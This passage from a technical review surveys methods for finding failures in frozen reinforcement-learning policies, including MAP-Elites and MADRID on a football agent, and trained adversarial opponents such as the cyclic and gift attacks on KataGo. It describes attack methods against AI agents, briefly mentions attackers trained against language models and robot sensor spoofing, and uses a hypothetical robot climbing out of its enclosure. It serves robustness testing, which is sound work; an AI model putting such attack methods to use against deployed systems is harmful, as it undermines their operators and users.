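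When the search ends, the stored levels become the test report. For each level, the tester should record the settings, the failures in fresh runs, and a reference run that succeeded. Fresh runs are needed because the worst scores in the search are partly due to bad luck. If the method creates levels by editing earlier ones, the tester should also record which level each copy came from, because five hundred failing levels descended from the same three mazes may well reveal only a few distinct faults.

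Because the target policy is fixed, the tester can train the antagonist for as long as the computing budget allows. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* notes that, for a given budget, estimating regret more accurately means evaluating fewer environments. The scores that take less compute need a value estimate, which developers may not supply with a finished policy. A tester can train one on the policy's runs, unless the policy was pretrained without a task reward.

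### Building environments from a policy's own failures

*From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2026) starts with a finished policy and looks for what its failures have in common. Its system, WEDGE, tests agents that search simulated homes for an object such as a bowl or a laptop. WEDGE runs the frozen policy on a diagnostic set of episodes and records measurements of each, such as the number of rooms and how far the agent must walk before the target comes into view. A language model receives 15 successes and 15 failures and proposes features that might explain the difference. It writes each feature as a short program that WEDGE can run on every episode.

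A proposed feature has to pass four checks on the diagnostic set:

- The program works on at least 95% of the episodes and doesn't always give the same value.
- The feature isn't nearly a copy of one that WEDGE has already accepted (a rank correlation below 0.85).
- Success rates in the lowest and highest thirds of the feature's values differ significantly and by at least 10 percentage points. With cut-offs set on 70% of the episodes, the difference must have the same direction and be at least 5 points in the other 30%.
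- Adding the feature improves a simple model's predictions of success.

For an agent trained by reinforcement learning in the same simulator, the strongest feature was how much of the target's room has a clear view of the target, with a 28.5-point difference in success. For Uni-NaVid, a navigation model trained on other scenes, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose model, the strongest feature was the share of the route the agent must walk before the target becomes visible, with a difference of about 37 points for each.

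Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence that policies have their own weaknesses, but two very different agents shared the strongest weakness. A target that stays hidden for most of the route is harder for any agent to find, so this feature may largely reflect the difficulty of the episode rather than a weakness particular to the policy. Comparing each policy with a reference on the same episodes would help separate the two explanations.

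WEDGE then builds new episodes around the strongest feature by moving the target, changing the starting point or generating a new house. It discards any episode without a valid route and runs the frozen policy five times on each of the rest. It keeps an episode for further training if the policy succeeds two or three times. The alternatives in the table used the same number of training examples, chosen either at random or because the agent had trouble with them.

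| Success rate in the simulator | Before | Random examples | Hard examples | WEDGE, one round | WEDGE, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning agent | 82.1% | 82.3% | 82.4% | 85.4% | 85.6% |
| Uni-NaVid | 51.6% | 46.6% | 53.1% | 54.5% | 55.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.0% | 40.7% | 41.8% | 43.7% | 44.3% |

Zhang and colleagues give no error bars, but the reinforcement-learning agent's 3-point lead over hard examples after one round is more than twice the standard error expected from 1,550 test episodes. Gemini's 1.9-point lead comes from only 300 episodes and could easily be due to chance. Uni-NaVid also improved in a separate set of scanned buildings, from 69.2% to 73.4%, while training on hard examples left it at 69.0%.

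For testing, the number of policy runs the search needs is more informative than the training gains. To collect the same number of hard target placements for the reinforcement-learning agent, WEDGE needed about 21,000 runs, while a search without the feature needed 42,000. Finding the features took only about ten language model calls per agent. Halving the number of runs is useful, but modest compared with the gains from failure predictors on very rare failures.

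A tester would have to change WEDGE's final filter, which keeps an episode only if the policy succeeds in two or three of five runs. An episode that the policy solves half the time has a 62.5% chance of passing, one that it solves a tenth of the time has an 8% chance, and one that it never solves has none. The filter suits training, but it discards the worst failures even though the simulator has already confirmed that a route exists. The language model also builds features only from the measurements it receives, so if the policy fails because of the floor's colour and nobody recorded it, WEDGE can't propose colour as the cause.

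## Collecting different failures: quality-diversity search

A search guided by a single score tends to return the same failure many times. It copies and alters whatever scores highest, and most of the altered copies resemble their parents. Suppose a driving policy has two faults, one scoring 0.9 and the other 0.8, and a search starts with equal numbers of test cases for each. If test cases leave copies in proportion to their scores, those with the first fault outnumber the others by about 34 to 1 after 30 generations (1.125³⁰ ≈ 34), even though the second fault is almost as bad. Many evolutionary algorithms try to preserve variety, for example by mutating more when progress stalls, but they still tend to settle early on one or a few good solutions, according to *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015).

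In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) extended Indago, the tool that alters old failures to raise the predicted risk. Their version, Indago-Nexus, also scores how much a new test case differs from those already selected. They ran each tool 50 times per task and grouped the failing runs by the path taken to count the kinds of failure. In parking, the medians were 14.5 failures of 5 kinds for Indago and 10 failures of 7 kinds for Indago-Nexus. In at least half of Indago's parking runs, all the failing test cases had similar starting conditions and fell into a single group. In driving, the median number of kinds rose from 3 with Indago to 5.5 with Indago-Nexus. Both tools found only one kind in the humanoid task, but the researchers tracked only the robot's vertical movement, and most falls probably look alike on that measure.

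Bartlett and colleagues also report that Indago-Nexus reached the first failure 18% to 67% sooner than Indago. Indago's times hardly varied between runs, which suggests that it searches for a fixed period before running any tests. Indago-Nexus stops searching when progress stalls, which may account for much of the time saved.

### MAP-Elites step by step

Quality-diversity search changes which test cases compete with each other. In MAP-Elites, the algorithm that Mouret and Clune introduced, a test case competes only with others that produced similar behaviour. The tester chooses a score and a behaviour descriptor, a short vector of measurements that summarises a run. Dividing each measurement into ranges gives a grid of cells, called the archive. The search then works as follows:

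1. Generate some random test cases, run the policy on each and place them in the cells that match their descriptors. If two belong in the same cell, keep the one with the higher score.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a slightly altered copy of its test case.
3. Run the policy on the copy and measure its score and descriptor.
4. Store the copy in the cell that matches its descriptor if that cell is empty or its occupant has a lower score. Otherwise discard the copy.
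5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.

Suppose a tester scores driving test cases by the number of crashes in ten runs, and describes each one by the car's average speed and the side of the road it drifts towards. After step 1, the archive holds four test cases with these scores:

| | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifts left | 2 | empty | 9 |
| Drifts right | 1 | 4 | empty |

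The search then makes three copies:

| Parent | Behaviour of the copy | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, left (9) | Fast, left | 7 | Discarded, because the cell already holds a 9 |
| Fast, left (9) | Medium, left | 3 | Stored in the empty cell |
| Medium, left (3) | Slow, left | 5 | Replaces the 2 |

A search that kept only the four highest scores would have accepted the 7 and dropped the 1, leaving two versions of the fast drift to the left and no slow drift to the right. In the example, a copy also landed in a different cell from its parent. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which searching all the cells together found better solutions for each cell than searching each cell separately, and they suggest moves like this as a reason.

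The archive keeps the worst test case found for each kind of behaviour, even if the policy handles it nearly every time, so an occupied cell doesn't necessarily contain a failure. If a cell is empty, the archive doesn't show whether no test case produces that combination of measurements or the search missed one that does.

Descriptors have to be short because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of measurements, as Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret point out in *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive* (2016). With ten ranges per measurement, two measurements give 100 cells and six give a million. Their variant keeps the archive small by dividing the space into a fixed number of regions, but the regions get coarser as measurements are added. A thousand regions in six dimensions are about as coarse as a grid with three ranges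 per measurement.

### MADRID and the football policy

In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) combined MAP-Elites with regret in a tool called MADRID. They tested TiZero, a policy that plays eleven-a-side football in the Google Research Football simulator. TiZero's developers had trained it for 45 days on a large computing cluster, and it had beaten earlier methods by a wide margin. It controls each of the ten outfield players separately, while the game controls the goalkeepers.

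A test case consists of the starting positions of the 20 outfield players and the ball, given as 42 numbers. Play stops at the first goal or after 128 steps, compared with 3,000 steps in a full match. The descriptor is the ball's starting position, which falls into one of 160 areas covering the pitch. The archive also separates test cases by reference policy. There are 51 of these: 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training, and the simulator's easy, medium and hard built-in bots. Each combination of ball area and reference policy has its own cell, which makes 8,160 cells. For each cell, the search looks for player positions from which the reference policy most outperforms TiZero.

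To score a test case, MADRID has the reference play against TiZero, then has TiZero play against itself from the same positions:

estimated regret = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero),

where V(A, B) is 1 if A scores, −1 if B scores and 0 if nobody does. The tool averages this over four repetitions, so the result lies between −2 and 2. Suppose the reference scores in three games out of four and the other is goalless, while TiZero, playing from the reference's side, scores once, concedes once and draws twice. The estimated regret is 0.75 − 0 = 0.75.

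Samvelyan and colleagues used a variant of MAP-Elites that is more selective about which test cases it mutates. Each mutation adds random noise to the positions of the players and the ball, with a standard deviation of 0.1, where the starting positions span an area of 1.8 by 0.8. A run of 5,000 iterations took about eight and a half days on one GPU and ten CPUs.

The MADRID paper compares its method with two simpler searches. The first drew random positions and kept no archive. Its average regret was slightly below zero because TiZero is stronger than all the reference policies from random positions. The second kept an archive but filled it with new random positions instead of altered copies of stored ones. It matched MADRID early on, then fell behind. Only the second comparison shows that mutation helps. The first search's average covers every position it drew, while MADRID's covers only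 the worst cases it kept, so MADRID would score higher than the first search even if mutation did nothing.

In about 90% of the test cases MADRID generated, the reference policy did better than TiZero, although TiZero was nominally stronger. The references scored against TiZero about 70% of the time. Luck may have raised both figures, because football is noisy and each test case was repeated only four times. If a reference is no better than TiZero from certain positions, and each side has a 30% chance of scoring in any game, the estimated regret will still be 1 or more about 5% of the time. If 50 such test cases are tried in a cell, there is a 94% chance that at least one will get a score this high by luck, and MAP-Elites keeps the highest. The test cases in the finished archive therefore need fresh reruns, as any search's findings do.

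### What a person can read off the grid

The archive for one reference policy is a map of the pitch, coloured by regret, that shows where TiZero is most vulnerable. On average, regret was higher when the ball started near the goal the reference was attacking. One cell reached 1.75, which requires the reference to score against TiZero in most games and TiZero to concede in most games against itself from the same positions. Only goals affect regret, and play lasts 128 steps, so mistakes in midfield may seldom lead to a goal before time runs out. Low regret there is therefore weak evidence that TiZero plays well.

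Finding out what TiZero did wrong took people. Samvelyan and colleagues looked at the highest-scoring test cases and described 11 weaknesses. The most striking were:

- It often passed to players who were clearly offside, which gave away free kicks, while the references kept the ball and scored.
- It shot into its own goal without being forced to.
- It finished poorly, shooting from narrow angles or at a full sprint, or hesitating until the goalkeeper took the ball.
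- Its defenders always sprinted and tried to block opponents rather than tackle them, so an attacker moving slowly could walk past three of them.
- Its whole team sometimes ran back to defend while one attacker stood alone with the ball near the opponents' goal.

None of these weaknesses corresponds to a cell. Offside passes can happen with the ball in many places, and one cell can hold test cases that expose different mistakes. The grid spread the search over the pitch, which gave the researchers varied games to watch, but they had to recognise the patterns themselves.

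The built-in bots were useful references despite being weak. They revealed about as much regret as versions of TiZero from the middle of its training, and they exposed its tendency not to pass to better-placed teammates. The other 48 references are earlier versions of the same policy, so a habit TiZero learned early and kept would produce little regret against most of them.

Samvelyan and colleagues didn't compare MADRID with human testers watching TiZero's normal matches, so it is hard to say how much of this a person would have found without it. Anyone who watched a few ordinary matches could have noticed that the players never stop sprinting. The unforced own goals probably needed a search, since a strong team may rarely get into the positions that lead to them. But the mutated positions might never occur in a real match.

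Since the ball's position doesn't depend on the policy, a tester can compare two policies' maps directly. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses several policies to select test cases that are challenging in general, so testers can reuse them on the next policy. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, extends quality-diversity search to prompts for language models.

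### Describing the run instead of the test case

MADRID's descriptor is known before the game starts. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) instead describes what the policy does during the run, so two very different test cases share a cell if they lead to similar behaviour. The researchers compared MAP-Elites with random testing, MDPFuzz and novelty search, which ignores the score and looks only for new behaviour. Each method ran 5,000 tests with each of ten random seeds. The researchers switched off the simulators' randomness, so a test case always produced the same run, and measured behaviour on a 50 × 50 grid.

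| | Lunar Lander | BipedalWalker | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test case sets | the initial push | 15 obstacles | the positions of taxi, passenger and destination |
| Descriptor | horizontal position and vertical speed at first contact with the ground | average distance from the goal and average tilt of the body | number of actions to pick up the passenger, then to drop them off |
| Failures found by MAP-Elites, compared with random testing | up to 206% more | 30% more | up to 12% more |
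| By novelty search | up to 152% more | 56% more | 23% fewer |
| By MDPFuzz | about the same | 17% more | 27% fewer |

MAP-Elites was the only method that beat random testing in all three tasks. Its results on diversity, the purpose of the method, are weaker. In Lunar Lander, its failures filled 189% more cells than those from random testing, but the number of failures grew by about the same factor, so the average number of failures per cell hardly changed. In the other two tasks, no method's failures filled significantly more cells than random testing's. Kang and colleagues' longer comparison had a similar result in BipedalWalker, where quality-diversity search found barely more groups of crashes than random testing.

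Failures that differ on the descriptor can also end the same way. In Lunar Lander, the final states of the failures from quality-diversity search were up to 30% closer together than those from random testing. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the spacecraft first touched down in many different places, then slid towards the pad and hit the same edge of the landscape. The descriptor records nothing after the first contact with the ground, so it counts these as different behaviours, though an engineer might well call them one fault.

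Their score, the policy's total reward, also creates a practical problem. Each cell in the archive keeps the entry with the lowest reward, so a clumsy success replaces a crash with the same descriptor if it earns less. A tester should therefore save every failure separately.

### The choice of descriptor

A quality-diversity search promotes variety only in the dimensions that someone chose to measure. If the descriptor is distance walked and body tilt, the legged robot's climb out of its enclosure may land in the same cell as an ordinary stumble. The archive then keeps only the one with the higher score, and the score wasn't designed to reward climbing. Adding height above the floor to the descriptor would give the climb its own cell, but a tester would think to add it only if they already suspected that the robot might climb.

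The choice of descriptor matters even among sensible options. In BipedalWalker, Mazouni and colleagues tried four pairs of measurements from a list that also included the force on the joints and how often both feet left the ground. Depending on the pair, MAP-Elites found between 11.5% and 30% more failures than random testing, while novelty search found anywhere from about 20% fewer to 90% more. Because novelty search doesn't use a score, its results depend almost entirely on the descriptor. This is a serious problem for policies pretrained without a task reward, where novelty search would otherwise be the natural choice.

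A reasonable descriptor can capture the wrong differences between policies. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that trains a small group of policies to differ from one another. In an experiment with hand-designed descriptors, language models came to differ mostly in how they presented their answers rather than in their strategies. The paper recommends learning descriptors from data or from people's preferences.

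### Learning the descriptor

Most work on learned descriptors aims to train varied collections of policies, not to test one. *Diversity Through Occupancy Measure* (2025) builds a general-purpose descriptor from an estimate of a policy's occupancy measure, which is roughly how often the policy visits each state, so nobody has to choose features such as distance or tilt in advance. A tester could apply the same idea to a frozen policy by summarising the states it visits on each test case.

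A learned descriptor has to be stable, because if repeated runs of one test case land in different cells, the archive counts one behaviour as several. To check stability, *AutoQD* (2025), which also learns descriptors automatically, took up to 100 policies from each of four methods' archives, ran each policy 32 times and measured how much its descriptor varied. Testers can do the same with test cases before they trust the number of filled cells.

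The most direct evidence for testing comes from *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*, a later journal article by Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues, including some of the researchers who tested the lander and the walker. They leave the randomness on, use repeated runs to define a general behaviour space that needs no knowledge of the task, and conclude that quality-diversity search doesn't necessarily need such knowledge either. They also report that the search improves the diversity of faults "without significantly reducing fault discovery", a more cautious claim than the first paper's report of large increases in failures.

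General descriptors can also miss brief behaviours, because they give most weight to whatever varies most or lasts longest. If a robot does something alarming for two steps of a 300-step run, its occupancy measure changes by less than 1%, and the run will probably share a cell with hundreds of uneventful ones. A descriptor that records the most unusual moment of a run might separate it, but would also react to every glitch in the simulator.

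A tester can check any descriptor, learned or hand-made, by holding back a few measurements from the search and seeing whether the findings also differ on those. In Lunar Lander, the held-back final states showed that some of the apparent variety was superficial. Repeating the search with a different descriptor takes more runs but can uncover behaviour that the first archive had no cell for.

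## Training an opponent against a frozen policy

MADRID looks for football positions from which an existing opponent does better than the target policy, TiZero. A tester can instead train an adversarial policy, rewarding it whenever the target loses. This opponent reacts to the target throughout the run, so it can cause failures that take a hundred moves to set up. It can take only the actions available to any participant in the environment, so the situations it creates can really occur.

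### Turning a two-player game into a single-agent problem

When two players learn at the same time, each has to keep adjusting to the other. Freezing the target removes this difficulty, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, set out formally. Suppose the game is in state s, the opponent takes action a, and the target takes action b with probability π(b | s). The rules of the game then lead to state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a, b). Since π never changes, the opponent can treat the target's response as part of the environment:

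T_opp(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b), summed over the target's actions b.

The opponent's reward depends on the target's action in the same way, so training the opponent is an ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning problem. The opponent still has to learn by playing, because π is unknown even if the rules are known.

The lower bound that a successful attack puts on exploitability has an exact form. If exploitability is how much more the best possible opponent would earn against the target than against a perfect player, then

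exploitability(π) ≥ V(trained opponent, π) − V*,

where V* is the most that any opponent can earn against a perfect player. If the players take turns on each side of a game without draws, nobody can win more than half the time against a perfect player. An opponent that wins 97% of its games therefore shows an exploitability of at least 47 percentage points.

This reasoning applies only to zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Gleave and colleagues avoid cooperative tasks such as driving, where even the best policy may be exploitable and a crash may not be the target's fault.

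Testers can have three levels of access to the target:

- With outputs only, the opponent plays against the target and sees what it does. Gleave and colleagues worked this way.
- With query access, the tester can also run the target's network on any input, including positions that haven't come up in play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, used this to predict the target's replies while the opponent planned its moves.
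- With internal access, the opponent also sees the target's activations, the numbers its network computes on the way to an action. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, studied what this adds.

Developers testing their own policy normally have all three.

### Winning without playing well

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots that had learned by self-play, training against earlier versions of their opponents. In the game You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line while another humanoid tries to block it. The targets had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion timesteps. Each new opponent trained for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

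The new blocker won 86% of its games against the runner, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker. It never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without touching it. In a sumo game, where lying down loses, the opponent knelt in the middle of the ring. In 88% of games, one target fell over trying to tackle it. Against two other targets, the opponents won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary opponents did, so the method doesn't find a serious weakness every time.

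To find out how the blocker was winning, the researchers hid it from the runner by fixing the runner's reading of the blocker's position at a typical starting value. The table shows how often each blocker won.

| | Runner sees the blocker | Blocker hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Trained blocker | 86% | 1% |

When the runner can't see its opponent, it does much worse against an ordinary blocker, as expected, but far better against the trained one, winning 99% of games. The sight of the trained blocker must therefore be what makes the runner fall. These wins also show that the test was fair, since the same runner was able to beat the trained blocker.

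Seeing something unfamiliar isn't enough by itself to make the target policy lose. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and sumo, though they won 30% to 50% in a penalty shootout. The researchers also recorded the activations in the target's network and fitted a Gaussian mixture, the kind of density model MDPFuzz uses, to those from games against an ordinary opponent. The trained opponent produced the least likely activations under this model, but the random opponent's were only slightly more likely, and it hardly ever won outside the shootout. A monitor for unusual activations would therefore flag many harmless games too.

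Gleave and colleagues suspected that a target is easier to attack when the opponent controls more of the target's observations. In sumo, a humanoid opponent's joint positions take up 24 of the target's inputs, and a four-legged opponent's take up 15. The attack was much less effective on the four-legged robots. This fits the hypothesis, but four-legged robots are harder to topple, which could also explain the result.

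Retraining the runner against the trained blocker cut that blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. The researchers then trained a new blocker against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first blocker had. The new blocker lay where the runner would trip over it. It also beat the original runner, so the original runner had at least two weaknesses, and the first search had exposed only one.

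### What access to the target's internals adds

Casper and colleagues trained 20 targets to play football in the simulator that MADRID used, then trained four kinds of opponent against each. The first kind saw only the game. At every step, the second also saw the target's action probabilities and its estimate of how well it was doing, the third also saw the activations in the last layer of the target's network, and the fourth saw all of these. The target's estimate is useful to the opponent because, in a zero-sum game, a position that is good for the target is about equally bad for the opponent.

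The opponents that saw activations did as well after 5 million timesteps as the ordinary opponent did after 50 million. At the end of training, all three kinds of opponent with access to the policy's internals performed better than the ordinary opponent (p < 0.01 in each case).

These opponents could see what the target was about to do, but this internal access mostly saves training time. The target computes all this information from a game state that the opponent also observes, so an ordinary opponent could learn to predict it with enough practice. A tenfold saving is valuable if simulation is slow. However, an opponent built to read one network's activations can't easily play against another policy, which makes it harder to check whether the weakness transfers.

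Football points also measure only how badly the target loses. Casper and colleagues' results don't show whether access to the target's internals helps the opponent find different weaknesses or just exploit the same ones sooner.

### The cyclic attack on KataGo

The simulated robots were not especially good at their games, so their weaknesses might have come from limited skill. Wang and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo combines a neural network with a search that explores possible continuations before each move. The amount of search is measured in visits, and at 4,096 visits per move KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

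The researchers' training method, victim-play, differs from self-play in three ways:

1. The opponent plays a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves, so it learns to beat KataGo rather than to imitate it.
2. When the opponent looks ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. In ordinary self-play, it would assume that the other player thinks as it does.
3. The opponent starts from a random network and faces early, weak versions of KataGo first. Whenever it wins often enough, it moves on to a later version or one that searches more.

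Training the first opponent took about 20 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The opponent won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by tricking it into passing early and ending the game while it was behind on points. After Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could still change the result, the opponent lost all of its next 1,000 games.

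Training another opponent against this protected version produced the cyclic attack. The opponent lures KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The opponent also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary 2022 network at 4,096 visits, so the attack didn't depend on the passing rule. More search helped KataGo only a little. With ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

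Training this opponent took far more computation, about 2,200 GPU days, or 14% of what was used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues checked whether it beat KataGo simply by being a better player. Even amateurs beat it, although KataGo beats human players. This shows that the opponent wins by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it. As far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited either weakness before, although people could carry out the cyclic attack by hand once they had seen it. Wang and colleagues also tried several simple scripted strategies, one of which won almost half its games as white against the unprotected KataGo. None did well once the passing rule was in place. Someone with a few scripts could have found the passing weakness, so the cyclic weakness is much better evidence that training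 an opponent can find what people miss.

The attack also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs, without training against them. An attack trained against the newest KataGo network worked against one from a quarter of the way through training but not against a much earlier one, so developers who test one version can't assume the result holds for the next.

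### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games against a network using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues trained the opponent for about 1,150 more GPU days, and it then won 47% of games against the network at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the same attack.

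*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) then tested three defences, each against new attacks. The table combines the results of both studies.

| Target network | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, same defence for longer | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
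| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, more positions added | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The win rates depend on how long each attacker trained as well as on how robust the target is. The December 2023 network had trained more than twice as much on cyclic positions as the May 2023 network, but it lost more games, probably because the attack on it was better.

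KataGo's developer had been defending it by training it on known attacks. This cut the original attacker's win rate to 0%, but further training of the attacker brought the rate back up to 92%, using 8% of the computation spent on the defence. The 92% presumably comes from games with less search, since the attacker's win rate was 65% at 4,096 visits.

The same network also lost to the gift attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and plans to capture one back. The recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid, and KataGo loses a large group as a result. Training this attacker took 6% as much computation as training KataGo. The attack gets weaker when KataGo searches more. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the non-profit institute behind the research, KataGo's developer says the mistake is only two or three moves deep, so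 a little search can often catch it. The developer adds that the network's predictions in these positions don't change with the repetition rule, which almost never matters in ordinary games.

Tseng and colleagues next alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo soon won over 95% of games against the attacker it was training on. The ninth attacker, which had used 26% as much computation as the final network, still won 42% of games against that network at 65,536 visits.

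The attackers did poorly in three of the middle rounds, but the ninth attacker beat the networks from those rounds too, so the earlier attackers had missed weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues think they had got stuck during training. A tester who stopped at those rounds might have concluded that KataGo was now safe. Researchers can rarely check an apparently clean result like this.

At the time, KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board through small overlapping patches. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's developer was more than 70% confident that this design, combined with a shortage of examples, was the main cause of the network's weakness with rings of stones. A simple local rule for counting the empty points next to a group of stones would be right in more than 99.9% of cases, so training would do little to teach the network a rule that also works for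 rings.

Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top humans at 32,768 visits, but the retrained cyclic attack beat it in 78% of games even when it used 65,536. The original attacker, which had never played it, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. So convolutional design can't be the whole explanation, but the shortage of examples still could be, because the transformer also learned by self-play, where rings of stones are rare.

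### KataGo since 2024

KataGo itself has now moved to transformers. According to its training site, the first official release to support them came out in July 2026, the main training run began switching to them in late August, and the highest-rated network is now a transformer. The site describes them as stronger and more efficient than earlier models but doesn't mention resistance to cyclic or gift attacks. There seem to be no published attacks on these networks, so people outside the project can't tell whether the weakness remains. The 78% loss rate of Tseng and colleagues' transformer is a reason not to assume the new design has removed the weakness, but the new networks are stronger and may have seen many more cyclic positions.

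KataGo's ratings can't show how vulnerable the current network is to a new attacker. They come from more than two million games between KataGo networks, and the cyclic weakness persisted for years partly because such opponents never exploited it. To find out, someone would have to train an attacker against the current network and report how its win rate changes with computation and search.

### Many attackers, few weaknesses

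A trained opponent is good at proving that a weakness exists and showing how persistent it is. The gift attack becomes less effective as KataGo searches more, while the cyclic attack on the 2022 network still worked at ten million visits. A developer could counter the gift attack by allowing more search but would need a different solution for the cyclic attack.

Training more opponents is a poor way to count a policy's weaknesses. All nine attackers that Tseng and colleagues trained in repeated rounds used cyclic attacks, as did most of those they trained separately. The attacks differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. KataGo had to learn to handle each variation, although the differences hardly matter to a human player.

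KataGo's developer points out that an attacker has little incentive to explore further once it has found something that works. It will settle, more or less by chance, on one or two of the enormous number of possible positions with rings. This also explains why the defences kept failing, since training KataGo on a few of these positions leaves it vulnerable to the others.

Suppose a policy has two weaknesses, and each training run has a 90% chance of settling on the easier one. The chance that all ten of ten runs find that weakness is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and a tester who saw this could easily conclude that there was only one thing to fix. Ten runs of the cyclic attack on KataGo, at 2,200 GPU days each, would also use more compute than training KataGo did.

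### Making opponents differ

The most reliable way to find a second weakness has been to close off the first one and train again. Wang and colleagues found the cyclic attack this way after the passing trick, and Gleave and colleagues found the blocker that trips the runner. Closing off a weakness changes the target, so the tester also has to try the new attack on the original policy, as both groups did. A tester who can automatically recognise wins that rely on the first weakness could instead leave the target unchanged and give the opponent no reward for those wins.

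Another approach is to start the opponent's training from a different point. Tseng and colleagues trained two attackers from an early checkpoint of the original attacker, saved before it had learned the cyclic attack. One discovered the gift attack, but the other learned a cyclic attack again. MADRID instead gets variety from its archive of starting positions and, as Samvelyan notes, doesn't have to train an opponent.

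*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the opponent's reward function. Most opponents get a reward only for winning, which gives them little guidance early in training. In the paper's system, ARCS, GPT-4o writes four candidate reward functions, and ARCS briefly trains an opponent with each. GPT-4o then compares the results, picks the best function and uses it to write four more. After four rounds, ARCS trains the final opponent with the best reward function.

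ARCS then looks for critical states, where a mistake by the target would be especially harmful. It replaces some of the target's actions with random ones and checks where this does the most damage. The opponent gets extra reward when it makes a small change to the target's observations in these states that causes a large change in the target's actions. The table shows how often each kind of opponent succeeded.

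| | Reward for winning only | Fixed reward for helping itself and hurting the target | Reward written by GPT-4o | GPT-4o reward and critical states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo | 37% | 51% | 60% | 65% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 51% | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Penalty shootout | 68% | 80% | 87% | 91% |
| Motorway: merging | 33% | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Motorway: exit | 28% | 41% | 51% | 55% |
| Motorway: cutting in | 27% | 33% | 51% | 54% |

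The written rewards beat both alternatives in every task, but the first column is a weak baseline. It represents Gleave and colleagues' method, which won 86% of games in You Shall Not Pass in their own experiment, about the same as the full version of ARCS. They reported the best of five training runs, which may partly explain why their result is higher than the one in the first column.

It is also unclear how many of these wins expose a flaw in the target. In sumo, GPT-4o's reward favours standing upright, controlling the ring and unbalancing the other robot, all of which are part of wrestling well. An opponent trained on this reward may win because it is better at sumo, and Jiang and colleagues don't report the kind of loop that Wang and colleagues used to rule this out. The motorway tasks have the problem that led Gleave and colleagues to avoid driving tasks.

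ARCS measures how often attacks succeed but not how many different weaknesses they find. It keeps only the best reward from each round, so it may well discard an opponent that wins less often but in a new way. A tester could keep all the candidates and train each one fully, though nobody seems to have tried this. *GPT-Red* (2026), which trains attackers against language models, reports a related problem: its attackers often converged on a narrow class of strategies.

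A more direct solution is to give each attacker a different job. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) has agents write and revise programs that attack or defend a simulated robot, while an orchestrator assigns the attackers different kinds of attack. For example, some falsify the robot's goal or motion sensor readings, and others send competing commands to its motors. Without a defence, the attacks disrupted 30 of 40 humanoid missions. When the defence programs faced the attacks that had succeeded, the robot reached its goal in only 11 of 90 runs.

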